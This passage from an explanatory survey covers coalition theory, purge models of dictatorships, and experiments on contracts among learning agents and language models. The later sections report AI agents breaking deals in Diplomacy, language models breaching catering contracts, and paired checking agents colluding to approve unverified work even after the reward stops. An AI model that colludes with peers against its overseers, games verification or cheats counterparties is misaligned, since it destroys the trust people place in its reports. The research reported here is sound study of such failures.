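Whether this cooperation is good depends on who the players are. If two AI agents are supposed to report each other's misconduct, "cooperation" may mean that both keep quiet. The people who rely on those reports would then want the agents to know less about each other. Duclaux and colleagues suggest that designers should control this information, and expect large language models to show the same pattern. Their evidence comes from small handwritten programs playing one game. Some outcomes also depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation,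 but there is no longer a single threshold.

### Side deals and rewritten code

Even fully readable programs may fail to stop a coalition whose members can pay one another. In Cooper and colleagues' three-player example, players 2 and 3 could defect together. Player 1 can then take 3 from one of them and give it to the other, leaving them with 5 and 11. The player who expects 5 would rather cooperate and get 6. But the pair get 16 in total if they defect and only 12 if they cooperate, so the player with 11 could pay the other 3, leaving each with 8. Player 1 cannot prevent this because it can only move money between them. The job-sharing mediator does not have this weakness, because a group that leaves it increases its members' total waiting time.

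A conditional promise also works only if the code a player shows is the code that runs. Suppose a player shows the exact-copy program and then secretly replaces it with one that always defects. The opponent's program still cooperates, and the player gets 3. The players must lock their programs before the programs read one another, for example by putting them on a blockchain that nobody can alter.

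Even grim trigger can be credible if two players submit programs that follow it and cannot be changed. After a breach, both players may want to start over, but they cannot. If they can change the programs by mutual consent, they still need a punishment that the victim would refuse to drop, such as penance.

But a program that nobody can change will punish even an accidental defection forever. The owners could allow changes by mutual consent only until the first defection. This would let them fix any errors they noticed before then, but not cancel a punishment once it had begun.

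## 2006 onward: ruling coalitions whose members foresee the next purge

In a dictatorship, there is usually no court or unchangeable program to hold members of the ruling group to their promises. Several members can agree to throw out the rest and divide the victims' share of the spoils. But some of the survivors can then do the same to the others, without the others' consent. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied who stays in power when everyone can foresee these later purges.

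In their model, each player i has a fixed amount of power γᵢ, which could represent soldiers, votes or followers. A group can expel everyone else if it holds more than a share α of the current total power, where α is at least 1/2. Expelled players get nothing and never return. When the purges end, the survivors divide a fixed prize in proportion to their power, so a member of the final group X gets a share γᵢ/γ_X, where γ_X is the group's total power. Each player therefore wants to be in the final group, but with as little total power in it as possible.

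Suppose A, B and C have powers 3, 4 and 5, and a purge requires a simple majority of power. A and B together could expel C, which would raise A's share from 3/12 to 3/7. But B would then have 4 of the remaining 7 and would expel A. A foresees this and refuses. The weaker member of any other pair would also be expelled next, so all three stay.

If D joins with power 10, A, B and C have 12 of the total 22, so they can expel D, the strongest player, and leave D with nothing. They know that none of them will be expelled next. D can't prevent this by recruiting allies, because D outweighs any two of the others combined and would expel them afterwards.

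### Finding the ultimate ruling coalition

Acemoglu and colleagues call the group that remains the *ultimate ruling coalition*. They derive it from four axioms, which can be stated as follows for a society N:

- **Inclusion:** the coalition contains at least one player, and all its members come from N.
- **Power:** it holds more than the share α of N's power.
- **Self-enforcement:** if the process started again with only its members, all of them would stay.
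- **Rationality:** no other group that meets these conditions has less total power.

Unless two groups have exactly the same power, only one coalition satisfies all four. The search for it starts with single players, who are self-enforcing because they have nobody left to expel, and moves on to pairs, trios and larger groups in turn. A group is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller self-enforcing group with more than α of its power. If the whole society passes this test, everyone stays. Otherwise, the ultimate ruling coalition is the weakest self-enforcing group that is strong enough to expel the rest.

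Like coalition-proofness, the procedure builds up from small groups and counts only threats that would last. The members of the selected group have enough power to take over, and each gets more in that group than in any other lasting outcome. They can take over in a single purge, and later purges matter only because fear of them determines who joins the first.

### When strength is a liability

With a simple majority, a pair can last only if its members are equally powerful. Otherwise the stronger one expels the other. Acemoglu and colleagues concluded that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person ones. (A junta is a small group, often of military officers, that rules together.)

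By the same reasoning, two separate self-enforcing groups cannot merge into a self-enforcing one, because the stronger would expel the weaker. A single player counts as self-enforcing, so a self-enforcing group always stops being self-enforcing when it gains one member. The same happens when it loses one, because if the smaller group were self-enforcing, the original group, which has one more member, could not have been.

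Adding a member may restore stability. Suppose E, with power 20, joins A, B, C and D. The other four have a combined power of 22 and could expel E, but D refuses because it would be expelled next. E outweighs any three of the others combined, so it could later expel anyone who helped it remove another member. Nobody therefore helps E, and all five stay.

Small changes in power can completely change the outcome. The table shows what happens when a newcomer joins A, B and C.

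| Newcomer's power | Who remains | Newcomer's share of the prize |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | A, B and C | None |
| Between 1 and 5 | A, B and the newcomer | Between 1/8 and 5/12 |
| Between 5 and 12 | A, B and C | None |
| Above 12 | The newcomer alone | All |

A newcomer with power 4.9 replaces C, because A and B prefer the weaker partner, but one with power 5.1 gets nothing. A stronger newcomer would gain only if it could defeat the other three together.

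Requiring a larger majority can make the ruling group smaller. If a purge needs 58% of the power, A and B, who hold 58.3%, can expel C. B then has only 57.1% of the remaining power, which is too little to expel A. If a purge needs more than two-thirds, B and C expel A instead. In both cases, neither member of the remaining pair can expel the other under the stricter rule, so the two can safely expel the third player.

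### Do juntas end in personal rule?

Players in the basic model share the prize only after the last purge, so nobody can profit from belonging to a temporary group. In 2009, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin studied whether juntas lead to personal rule in an infinite-horizon version, where players' patience matters.

Suppose A, B and C share a prize of 1 every year, and only one purge can take place each year. If A helps B expel C, A gets 3/7 this year and nothing after B strikes next year. If all three stay, A gets 1/4 every year. In terms of average payoffs, A will join the purge if

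(3/7)(1 − δ) > 1/4, that is, if δ < 5/12.

Patient players therefore keep the junta of three together, while impatient ones can reduce it to a single ruler. When δ is between 1/3 and 5/12, the only purge that can begin is A and B removing C, because neither A nor B would join C. B then ends up ruling alone, although C was stronger.

### Constitutions and clubs

In 2012, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin extended the theory to constitutions and the membership of clubs. Each possible arrangement determines what people earn and who has the power to change it. If people are patient enough, an arrangement lasts unless those who can change it prefer another that would itself last.

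*Formal Models of Nondemocratic Politics* (Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik, 2016) explains that rulers may reject a constitution that would benefit them because they fear what it would lead to. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) gives an example with an autocrat and a middle class. These are illustrative yearly payoffs.

| | Autocracy | Limited constitution | Full democracy |
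|---|---|---|---|
| Autocrat | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Middle class | 1 | 4 | 6 |

Both sides prefer the limited constitution to autocracy, because the middle class invests more when its property is safer. But the constitution gives the middle class the power to choose the next arrangement, and it will choose full democracy. If the autocrat agrees to the constitution, the autocrat gets 7 for one year and 3 from then on. Reform pays only if

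7(1 − δ) + 3δ > 5, that is, if δ < 1/2.

A patient autocrat therefore keeps a system that is worse for everyone.

When each member of a club has one vote, the stable sizes depend on how ties are treated. If a tie blocks an expulsion, neither member of a pair can expel the other, so a pair is stable. In a club of three, two can expel the third. A club of four is stable because if three expelled the fourth, one of them would be expelled next. The stable sizes are 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If members instead differ slightly in power, there are no ties, and the stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. The prediction about two-person juntas therefore holds only if neither member has a veto.

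Egorov and Sonin also consider when members of an oligarchy would rather compete in open elections. Holding office brings a material rent R, such as oil money, and personal satisfaction B. If N politicians choose the ruler among themselves by lottery, each expects (R + B)/N. In an open election, they compete by promising the whole rent to voters, so the winner keeps only B. Nobody calls in the voters as long as

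(R + B)/N > B.

With four politicians and B equal to 2, this holds if R is 12 but fails if R drops to 3. Egorov and Sonin give the example of Mexico, which moved from one-party rule to competitive elections in the 1990s, when oil prices collapsed.

### Stalin's Politburo and other evidence

Egorov and Sonin apply the five-player example to Joseph Stalin's succession. Stalin has power 20, his security chief Lavrentiy Beria has 10, and Nikita Khrushchev, Georgy Malenkov and Nikolai Bulganin have 3, 4 and 5. The five form a stable coalition. When Stalin dies, the remaining four are no longer stable, and the three weakest eliminate Beria. In 1953, Beria's colleagues arrested him less than four months after Stalin's death, and he was executed that December.

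The story shows how a leader's death can endanger the next strongest person. It is weak evidence for the model, since the numbers were chosen to illustrate it. The model also implies that the last three should have stayed together, but by 1958 Khrushchev had pushed out both Malenkov and Bulganin.

Broader evidence supports the idea that dictators need partners. According to Egorov and Sonin, historians Yoram Gorlizki and Oleg Khlevniuk found that even Stalin, in his last decade, could not act without building a temporary coalition. Patrick Francois, Ilia Rainer and Francesco Trebbi found in 2015 that African ruling coalitions were relatively large and represented ethnic groups roughly in proportion to their size. The 2015 finding fits the prediction that a ruling coalition need not be the smallest possible majority, but it doesn't confirm the more surprising prediction that the strongest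 group may be left out.

Coups are common enough to make the fear of colleagues reasonable. Milan Svolik estimated that coups removed 205 of 303 authoritarian rulers between 1945 and 2002. But a purge alone is not evidence that a new ruling coalition has formed, because purges can have purposes other than increasing the survivors' shares. In a 2015 model by Roger Myerson, a ruler motivates supporters by combining rewards for service with random purges. Other researchers have used the purges under Stalin and Mao Zedong to study how violence affects the performance and selection of subordinates.

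### When nobody knows who is stronger

The model assumes that everyone knows everyone's power. Suppose A and B would learn which of them is stronger only after expelling C, and both think A is stronger with probability p. The winner would take the whole prize. A prefers this gamble to a quarter of the prize if p is above 1/4, and B prefers it to a third if p is below 2/3. Between these values they will expel C, although one of them is certain to be next. Uncertainty can break up a trio that would last if everyone knew who would win.

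Conspirators can also misjudge their strength. In June 1957, a majority of the Soviet party's Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, tried to remove Khrushchev. The larger Central Committee backed him, and he removed his main opponents.

Gehlbach and colleagues describe a 2009 model by Svolik in which supporters see a dictator's actions only imperfectly. The dictator can exploit this to take power from them gradually, without their noticing in time, and may eventually rule alone.

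Supporters who can see the leader's power growing can prevent this by changing leaders. In an example from Egorov and Sonin, a party has three factions with powers 3, 4 and 5, and the faction that provides the leader gains 1 in every period. Suppose the strongest faction leads and reaches 6. The other two have a combined power of 7, so they can still replace the leader, but if they wait much longer the leader's faction will outweigh them combined. They do best to give the post to the weakest faction, because that delays the next disruptive change the longest. Egorov and Sonin point to regular changes of leader in Mexico's Institutional Revolutionary Party and in the Chinese Communist Party after Mao. They also note that China has since abolished term limits for its leader.

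Karl Jandoc's 2016 dissertation, *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, finds that when survivors can accumulate power, self-enforcement may fail unless the model restricts the players' powers or the coalitions they can form. Some ways of dividing the prize can also make members disagree about which coalition to form. For example, if they divide part of the prize equally, weak members care more about having few partners, while strong members care more about having weak partners.

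In Piccione and Razin's *Coalition formation under power relations* (2009), players form coalitions whose relative power determines everyone's rank in society. Losing a power struggle need not mean elimination, and a stable social order always exists.

### Rulers who can bind themselves

D loses everything in the four-player example because D cannot make a believable promise. If it could, D might offer A 30% of the prize and B 35%, and keep 35%. Siding with C would give A only 25% and B only 33%, so both would help D expel C. A strong ruler can therefore gain from accepting limits on its power.

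Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, explains how such limits might arise without an outside court. A leader needs supporters to win power, but they have reason to fear that the leader won't reward them afterwards. In Myerson's model, every renegotiation-proof equilibrium has some constitutional limits on the leader. These limits last because a leader who breaks them loses the support needed to stay in office.

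Supporters can enforce such limits together only if they know when the leader has cheated one of them. Scott Gehlbach and Philip Keefer argued in 2011 that a ruling party can provide this information. If the leader seizes one member's property, the other members find out and can respond, but he may seize an outsider's property without anyone else knowing.

How often rules bind dictators is harder to establish. Gehlbach and colleagues cite Svolik's finding that about two-thirds of leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008 broke official rules or established conventions. The remaining third or so followed them, but this doesn't prove that the rules had any force, because the people in power may have followed rules that suited them.

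### What a purge costs

Purges in the basic model leave the prize intact, but real ones can destroy part of it. They may start a civil war, remove capable officials or discourage investment. If a purge destroys a share c of the prize, each survivor gains only if

1 − c > γ_X/γ_N,

where X is the group that remains and N is the group before the purge. In other words, the purge must destroy a smaller share of the prize than the victims' share of the power. D has 10/22 of the power, so A, B and C will leave D alone if removing D would destroy more than about 45% of the prize. A high enough cost can also protect two-person juntas. If B and A rule together with powers 4 and 3, B gains nothing by expelling A when this would destroy more than 3/7 of the prize.

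Killing a rival can also endanger the killer later. In another model by Egorov and Sonin, a ruler who defeats a challenger chooses whether to execute or spare them. Execution brings a period of safety, because a challenger who survives can try again. But whoever later overthrows a ruler who has executed rivals has more reason to execute that ruler, for fear of being killed if the ruler returns to power. Rivals can therefore remain in an equilibrium where they spare one another, or in one where every winner kills the loser. Losers could save themselves by promising never to return, but the heir to a throne cannot easily give up a hereditary claim. Egorov and Sonin therefore expect rulers to execute their predecessors more often in dynastic monarchies than in military dictatorships.

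## 2020 onward: contracts and coalitions among learning agents and language models

In the purge model, the strongest player can lose everything because it cannot credibly promise to spare its allies. Researchers can let software agents make credible promises by building contracts into a game, and then compare how the agents behave with and without them. Early experiments used reinforcement learning, in which an agent starts by acting at random and gradually favours the actions that have earned it the most reward. Experiments from 2026 mostly use large language models, the systems behind chatbots, whose training text includes a lot of game theory.

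### Alliances against a third player

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, used a game called Gifting. Each of three players starts with five chips of their own colour. On each turn, a player must either give one of these chips to another player or discard it. Whoever ends with the most chips wins a prize of 1, and players who tie for first share it.

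If everyone always discards, all three tie and get 1/3 each. Two players who gave each other their chips would get 1/2 each and leave the third with nothing. But either could do better by accepting a chip and then discarding its own, so the two face a kind of prisoner's dilemma. Always discarding is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, and three learning agents settled on it without forming an alliance. When Hughes and colleagues replaced one agent with a program that returned its neighbour's gifts, the neighbour learned to give.

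Contracts changed this by letting an agent name, on each turn, a partner, an action for that partner and an action for itself. If two agents made matching offers, the game forced both to carry them out. When two agents could sign contracts and the third could not, the two shared the prize and the third got 0. When all three could sign, they discarded fewer chips, but their rewards kept fluctuating during training as they competed for partners. Neither member of a pair has a strong reason to stay, because the player left out can offer either of them the same half share.

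Hughes and colleagues also tried weaker enforcement. An agent that signed a contract had six turns to keep its promise and lost 1 point if it failed. Agents that begin by acting at random break many of their contracts and would soon learn never to sign, so the researchers made them offer randomly chosen contracts at least half the time during training. Two-player alliances then formed again, although the agents gave away fewer chips than under binding contracts.

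In Miller and Watson's theory of coalitions, an outsider can do better than the insiders because it benefits from their efforts. In Gifting, the prize is fixed, so an alliance can gain only what the outsider loses.

### Broken promises in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players command armies and fleets in Europe. They negotiate before each turn and then all move at once. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game*, took agents trained first on human games and then by reinforcement learning, and let pairs of them make deals about the next turn. A deal was either a promise not to attack or an agreement on every move both sides would make.

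When deals were binding, agents that could make detailed deals won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that could not negotiate. Agents that could make peace deals won up to 56% more often. The advantage grew with the number of agents that could negotiate. Because the number of wins is fixed, the agents that could not negotiate won fewer games as a result.

Kramár and colleagues then let agents break their deals, and designed several types to exploit or defend against this.

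| Agent | Behaviour | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simple deviator | Ignores its deals when choosing a move | Beats agents that always keep their deals |
| Conditional deviator | Chooses its best move, assuming its partner will keep the deal | Wins two to three times as often as agents that always keep their deals |
| Binary negotiator | Keeps its deals, but stops negotiating with anyone who breaks one | Greatly reduces or removes the conditional deviator's advantage |
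| Sanctioning agent | Keeps its deals, and tries to make anyone who breaks one lose | Beats conditional deviators when most players are sanctioning agents |
| Learned deviator | Keeps its deals until breaking one looks profitable and safe | Wins 1.0% to 1.7% more often than sanctioning agents |

The learned deviator kept at least 99.7% of its deals. When it broke a peace deal, it did so on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. By then the other players had little time or strength to retaliate. Players in a repeated game with a known last round have the same reason to cheat near the end.

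The sanctioning agents' threat would be hard to sustain if they could choose whether to carry it out. Their designers built them to punish a cheat for the rest of the game, even when this lowers the agents' own chance of winning. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is only close to an equilibrium, because an agent can gain a little by breaking deals itself or by leaving the punishment to others. In the experiment, cheats and victims also had no way to agree to end a punishment early.

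### Contracts that need everyone's consent

Pairs in Gifting and Diplomacy could sign agreements without consulting anyone else. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies contracts that cover all the players. One agent proposes payments that depend on what each player does, and the contract takes effect only if all the others accept.

Suppose a contract requires a defector in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section to pay the other player 1.5. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 1.5 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector brings 0.5 instead of −1. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does. Both players will sign, because they expect 2 each with the contract and 0 without it.

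Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if everyone can observe the whole game and the proposer can choose any such payments, every subgame-perfect equilibrium produces the highest possible total payoff. The proposer offers the others only what they would get without a contract and keeps the rest, so it gains most when the total is as large as possible.

This differs from Ray and Vohra's result, in which players often leave an efficient agreement. Here a single refusal cancels the contract for everyone, so nobody can stay outside and profit from a contract among the rest. The theorem also requires that only one agent can propose contracts. If two can, the first may propose a wasteful contract to strengthen its position before the second proposes another.

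Christoffersen and colleagues tested groups of two, four and eight learning agents in five games. In Cleanup, one of the games, agents earn points by eating apples, which grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. Cleaning earns nothing, so agents trained separately did little of it. A contract could reward an agent for each piece of waste it removed. In nearly every game, contracts led to a higher total reward than separate training or voluntary gifts. The clearest exception was a two-agent harvesting game, where there were enough apples for both agents without a contract. In the prisoner's dilemma, groups of all three sizes reached the highest possible total with contracts.

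The training method counted the votes of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer, to help the agents learn which contracts to propose and accept. In a group of eight, it ignored five of the seven agents whose consent the theory requires, so the larger groups did not strictly test unanimous consent.

Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, had agents commit to actions instead of payments. Each agent announces what it will do, sees what the others have announced, and decides whether to commit. If all commit, they are bound to the announced actions; otherwise, they all choose freely. Two agents learned to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma under this rule, while agents without it learned to defect. Agents using the payment contracts from the 2023 study also ended up defecting. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the absence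 of a hand-picked set of contracts, so the earlier successes may have depended on researchers choosing suitable terms in advance.

In another of their games, if exactly one player gives way, that player gets −1 and the other gets 2. Otherwise, both get 0. No deal covering only a single round can benefit both players. When agents could commit to several rounds at once, they learned to take turns, which gives each an average of 0.5 per round.

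Zhu and colleagues also tested up to ten agents in a public-goods game, in which contributions grow by half and the agents share the total equally. The agents accepted more than 99% of the joint plans. The training method made acceptance more likely by penalising proposals that would leave anyone worse off. No agent could free-ride on a smaller agreement, as one player does in Ray's public-good example, because a single refusal released all ten. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the agents would have stayed together if nine could have gone ahead without the tenth.

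### Contracts that language models wrote themselves

*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduced a two-player test called CT-Bench. The players cross a small board of coloured squares, and each step uses up a chip that matches the square's colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue. A player who reaches the far corner earns 20 points, plus 5 for each remaining chip. On some boards, each player needs the other's chips to finish. On others, only one player can finish alone.

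Wyse and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama Maverick, Llama Scout and two sizes of Qwen 3, each playing against a copy of itself. Without a contract, a player could promise to pay for some of the other's steps and then not pay. On average, the models failed to keep 32% of these promises, either by choice or because they had run out of chips. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller Qwen model.

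In one version, the players could negotiate a contract before the first move. A program then transferred the chips whenever a player reached a square the contract covered. Contracts raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished in 79% of games with a contract, compared with 61% without one.

Contracts in ordinary language did worse than contracts in code. Another language model read the negotiation and decided which moves the contract covered, and both players finished in only 46% of the games where each needed the other. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares, but usually not enough, so the players had to arrange further trades. Players with ordinary-language contracts agreed on only half as many of these trades as players with code contracts, often because they thought the contract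 already gave them what they needed.

When only one player could finish alone, automatic contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. In about half of the contracts on these boards, both players agreed to pay for the same number of squares, although bargaining theory would predict that the stronger player demands more because it can do without a deal. The terms were less equal when contracts transferred points instead of chips. On 39% of these boards, only one player was to receive any points from the other.

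### Breaking a contract when it pays

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts that nothing enforces. A customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract, then take turns paying and delivering over 11 weeks. Ingredient prices can change and deliveries can go missing. The study used Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol.

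They reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but 15% of the contracts left at least one party worse off than no deal. Most of these harmful contracts arose when prices and deliveries were hard to predict. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) similarly finds that weaker models are more likely to accept supply contracts that leave them worse off. It compares the models with an equilibrium in which rational parties agree within two rounds whenever both can gain.

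Sajja and colleagues tested whether language models keep contracts by pairing them with a program that stops trading after a breach, a form of grim trigger. As a supplier, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. A program that always tried to comply failed in only about 3%, through bad luck. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games, usually by withholding the final payment after receiving all the goods.

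A customer who will never deal with the supplier again has reason to withhold the last payment. But if both sides reasoned backwards from that payment, as in any game with a known last round, they would never trade at all. The models mostly kept their contracts longer than this reasoning implies. They broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet as when they were hard, so difficulty does not explain the breaches.

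In one game, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered as promised until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients, then stopped. Petrosyan's payment schedules are meant to prevent this by keeping the remaining payments large enough to make staying worthwhile. Renegotiation might also have helped, but the game did not allow the parties to communicate after signing.

Telling the models not to break contracts first, or telling them that the parties would deal with each other again, reduced the breach rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models then usually earned less, especially as suppliers, which suggests that much of their earlier advantage over the compliant program had come from cheating.

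### An option that the buyer can renegotiate

In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one party can reopen a contract. A seller can spend $8,000 to adapt a machine for a particular buyer, which raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000. The buyer then makes a single offer, which the seller can accept or reject. Because nobody else wants the machine, accepting even $1,000 is better than getting nothing once the seller has spent the money. A seller who foresees this does not adapt the machine.

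An option to buy the machine for $15,000 can solve the problem, as long as the contract rules out a sale at any other price. The buyer will use the option only if the seller has adapted the machine, so the seller adapts it and both end up $7,000 better off. But this relies on there being no sale if the seller does not adapt the machine. The unadapted machine is still worth $10,000 to the buyer, so they could both gain by agreeing on a lower price. If the buyer can let the option lapse and make a new offer, the option no longer protects the seller.

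Yao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, and compared them with people in a 2011 laboratory experiment by Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz. The table shows how often the parties took part and the seller invested.

| Contract | Prediction | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No investment | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price of $15,000 | No investment | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option without renegotiation | Investment | 90.9% | 100% |
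| Option with renegotiation | No investment | 67.2% | 0% |

The models matched the subgame-perfect prediction in every game. People invested much more often under the renegotiable option than without a contract, although in theory the option protects them no better. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that a price in a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. A buyer may then offer more because the seller might angrily reject a low offer. When Yao and colleagues asked the models to respond to low offers after investing, the models accepted all 768. Buyers new to the game never offered more than $1,000 for an adapted machine.

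Yao and colleagues changed the prices so that a simple rule, such as investing whenever the option price exceeds the cost, would lose money. Of the 185 sellers who faced such a decision, 184 did not invest, so the models were not simply applying a rule that options protect investment. Removing the instruction to maximise profit did not change the investment pattern.

When the seller made the final offer instead of the buyer, the renegotiable option prevented investment. Without a contract, every seller adapted the machine and charged about $22,000, for a profit of about $14,000. With the option, the buyer could insist on paying $15,000 for an adapted machine, which would leave the seller with $7,000. An ordinary machine sold for about $10,000 with no adaptation cost, so no seller invested.

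These results come from a simple game where the parties meet once and cannot exchange messages, but they are still strong evidence that a contract which works between people may not work between models. The models' behaviour fits equilibrium theory much better in this game than in the catering game, where they had to plan over 11 weeks and deal with uncertain costs.

### Collusion after the reward has stopped

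Agents can also form agreements without a contract, sometimes against the interests of the people they work for. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of agents that check each other's work. The agents are supposed to approve only work they have fully verified, but the setting makes full verification impossible and the reward favours approval. Many pairs eventually began approving each other's work anyway. Cahyono saved their histories at that point and resumed them under different conditions. The table shows how often both agents approved work they had not properly verified.

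| Condition | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops and the agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each unverified approval brings an unexplained penalty | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The penalty comes with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops and both agents lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

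A self-enforcing agreement should end when one party can gain by breaking it, but these agents had little to gain. Once the reward stopped, they lost nothing by approving, and the penalty was no larger than the reward for a correct approval. A more informative comparison is with agents that had lost their memory, which faced the same incentives but followed the rule. The pairs' behaviour therefore depended on their shared history. One Gemini agent wrote, "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn," and then approved the work.

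Replacing one member broke up the pair, but the remaining agent did not fully return to following the rule. With no reward, the remaining agent still approved unverified work in 73% of cases for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. The newcomer never did. If the reward continued, the newcomer often learned to join in. Collusion returned within five episodes in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 runs when both agents were new. It also returned in 69 of 90 runs where the newcomer was a different model.

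Making proper verification possible worked much better. The agents then accepted only 2 of 135 pieces of work that Cahyono had deliberately made faulty. This suggests that they had learned to work around a rule they could not follow, rather than formed a lasting alliance against the people relying on them.

### Larger groups of language models

*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies how six language-model agents divide themselves into teams to answer questions. The agents were two each of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B, all models from 2024. In each round, one agent could move to another team or work alone. An episode ended when no agent would move, or after 30 rounds.

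Over 2,400 episodes, how often the agents reached a stable arrangement depended heavily on their instructions. The rate was 41.8% when they were simply asked where they wanted to be, 58.4% when they were asked to reason step by step, and 73.2% when they were also told to compare the teams' skills and the cost of working together. Mixed teams answered more questions correctly than teams built from a single model, but agents that were all GPT-4 or all Claude reached stable arrangements more often.

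Guo and colleagues tested stability by asking each agent whether it wanted to move, not by calculating whether it would gain. In their formula, a team's value is the average of its best scores in three skills, minus 0.15k^1.3 for a team of k members, and the members share it equally. With the published scores, every agent would get at least 0.51 alone and less than 0.20 in any larger team, so the only stable arrangement should be everyone working alone. Yet in an episode that Guo and colleagues describe as stable, a GPT-4 agent left its one-member team to join two others, which cut its payoff under the formula from 0.57 to 0.04. The 73.2% figure measures how often agents said they were content, and is poor evidence that they found an equilibrium.

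The test also covers only moves by one agent at a time. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which has the same restriction, proves a lower bound on the probability that a similar procedure leaves no single agent wanting to move. The bound falls as the number of agents grows.

Most of the other experiments also leave out deviations by groups or changes to signed terms.

| Study | Parties | Can some make a deal without the rest? | Can they change the terms? |
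|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | 3 | Yes, in pairs | They can sign new contracts once the old ones end |
| Kramár and colleagues | 7 | Yes, in pairs | They make new deals every turn |
| Christoffersen and colleagues | 2, 4 or 8 | No | No |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2 to 10 | No | They make a new plan each time the old one ends |
| Wyse and colleagues | 2 | Not applicable | No, but they can make further trades |
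| Sajja and colleagues | 2 | Not applicable | No |
| Yao and colleagues | 2 | Not applicable | Yes, under the renegotiable option |
| Guo and colleagues | 6 | No contracts | Agents can change teams one at a time |

Gifting comes closest to the theory of coalitions, because an outsider can tempt one of two allies to form a new pair. But the allies' agreement has already ended by then, so nobody has to break it. Some Diplomacy games contain several deviators, but each chooses its own moves without planning a betrayal with the others. None of these experiments lets several parties to a larger agreement break it under a joint plan.

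Researchers could test this by having language models run the three competing firms from the section on coalition-proof equilibrium and letting two of them talk privately before choosing their output. If the firms compete only once, coalition-proofness implies that the talks would change nothing. With a contract enforced by code, the two could commit to producing less, and the third firm would benefit from the higher price without signing anything.
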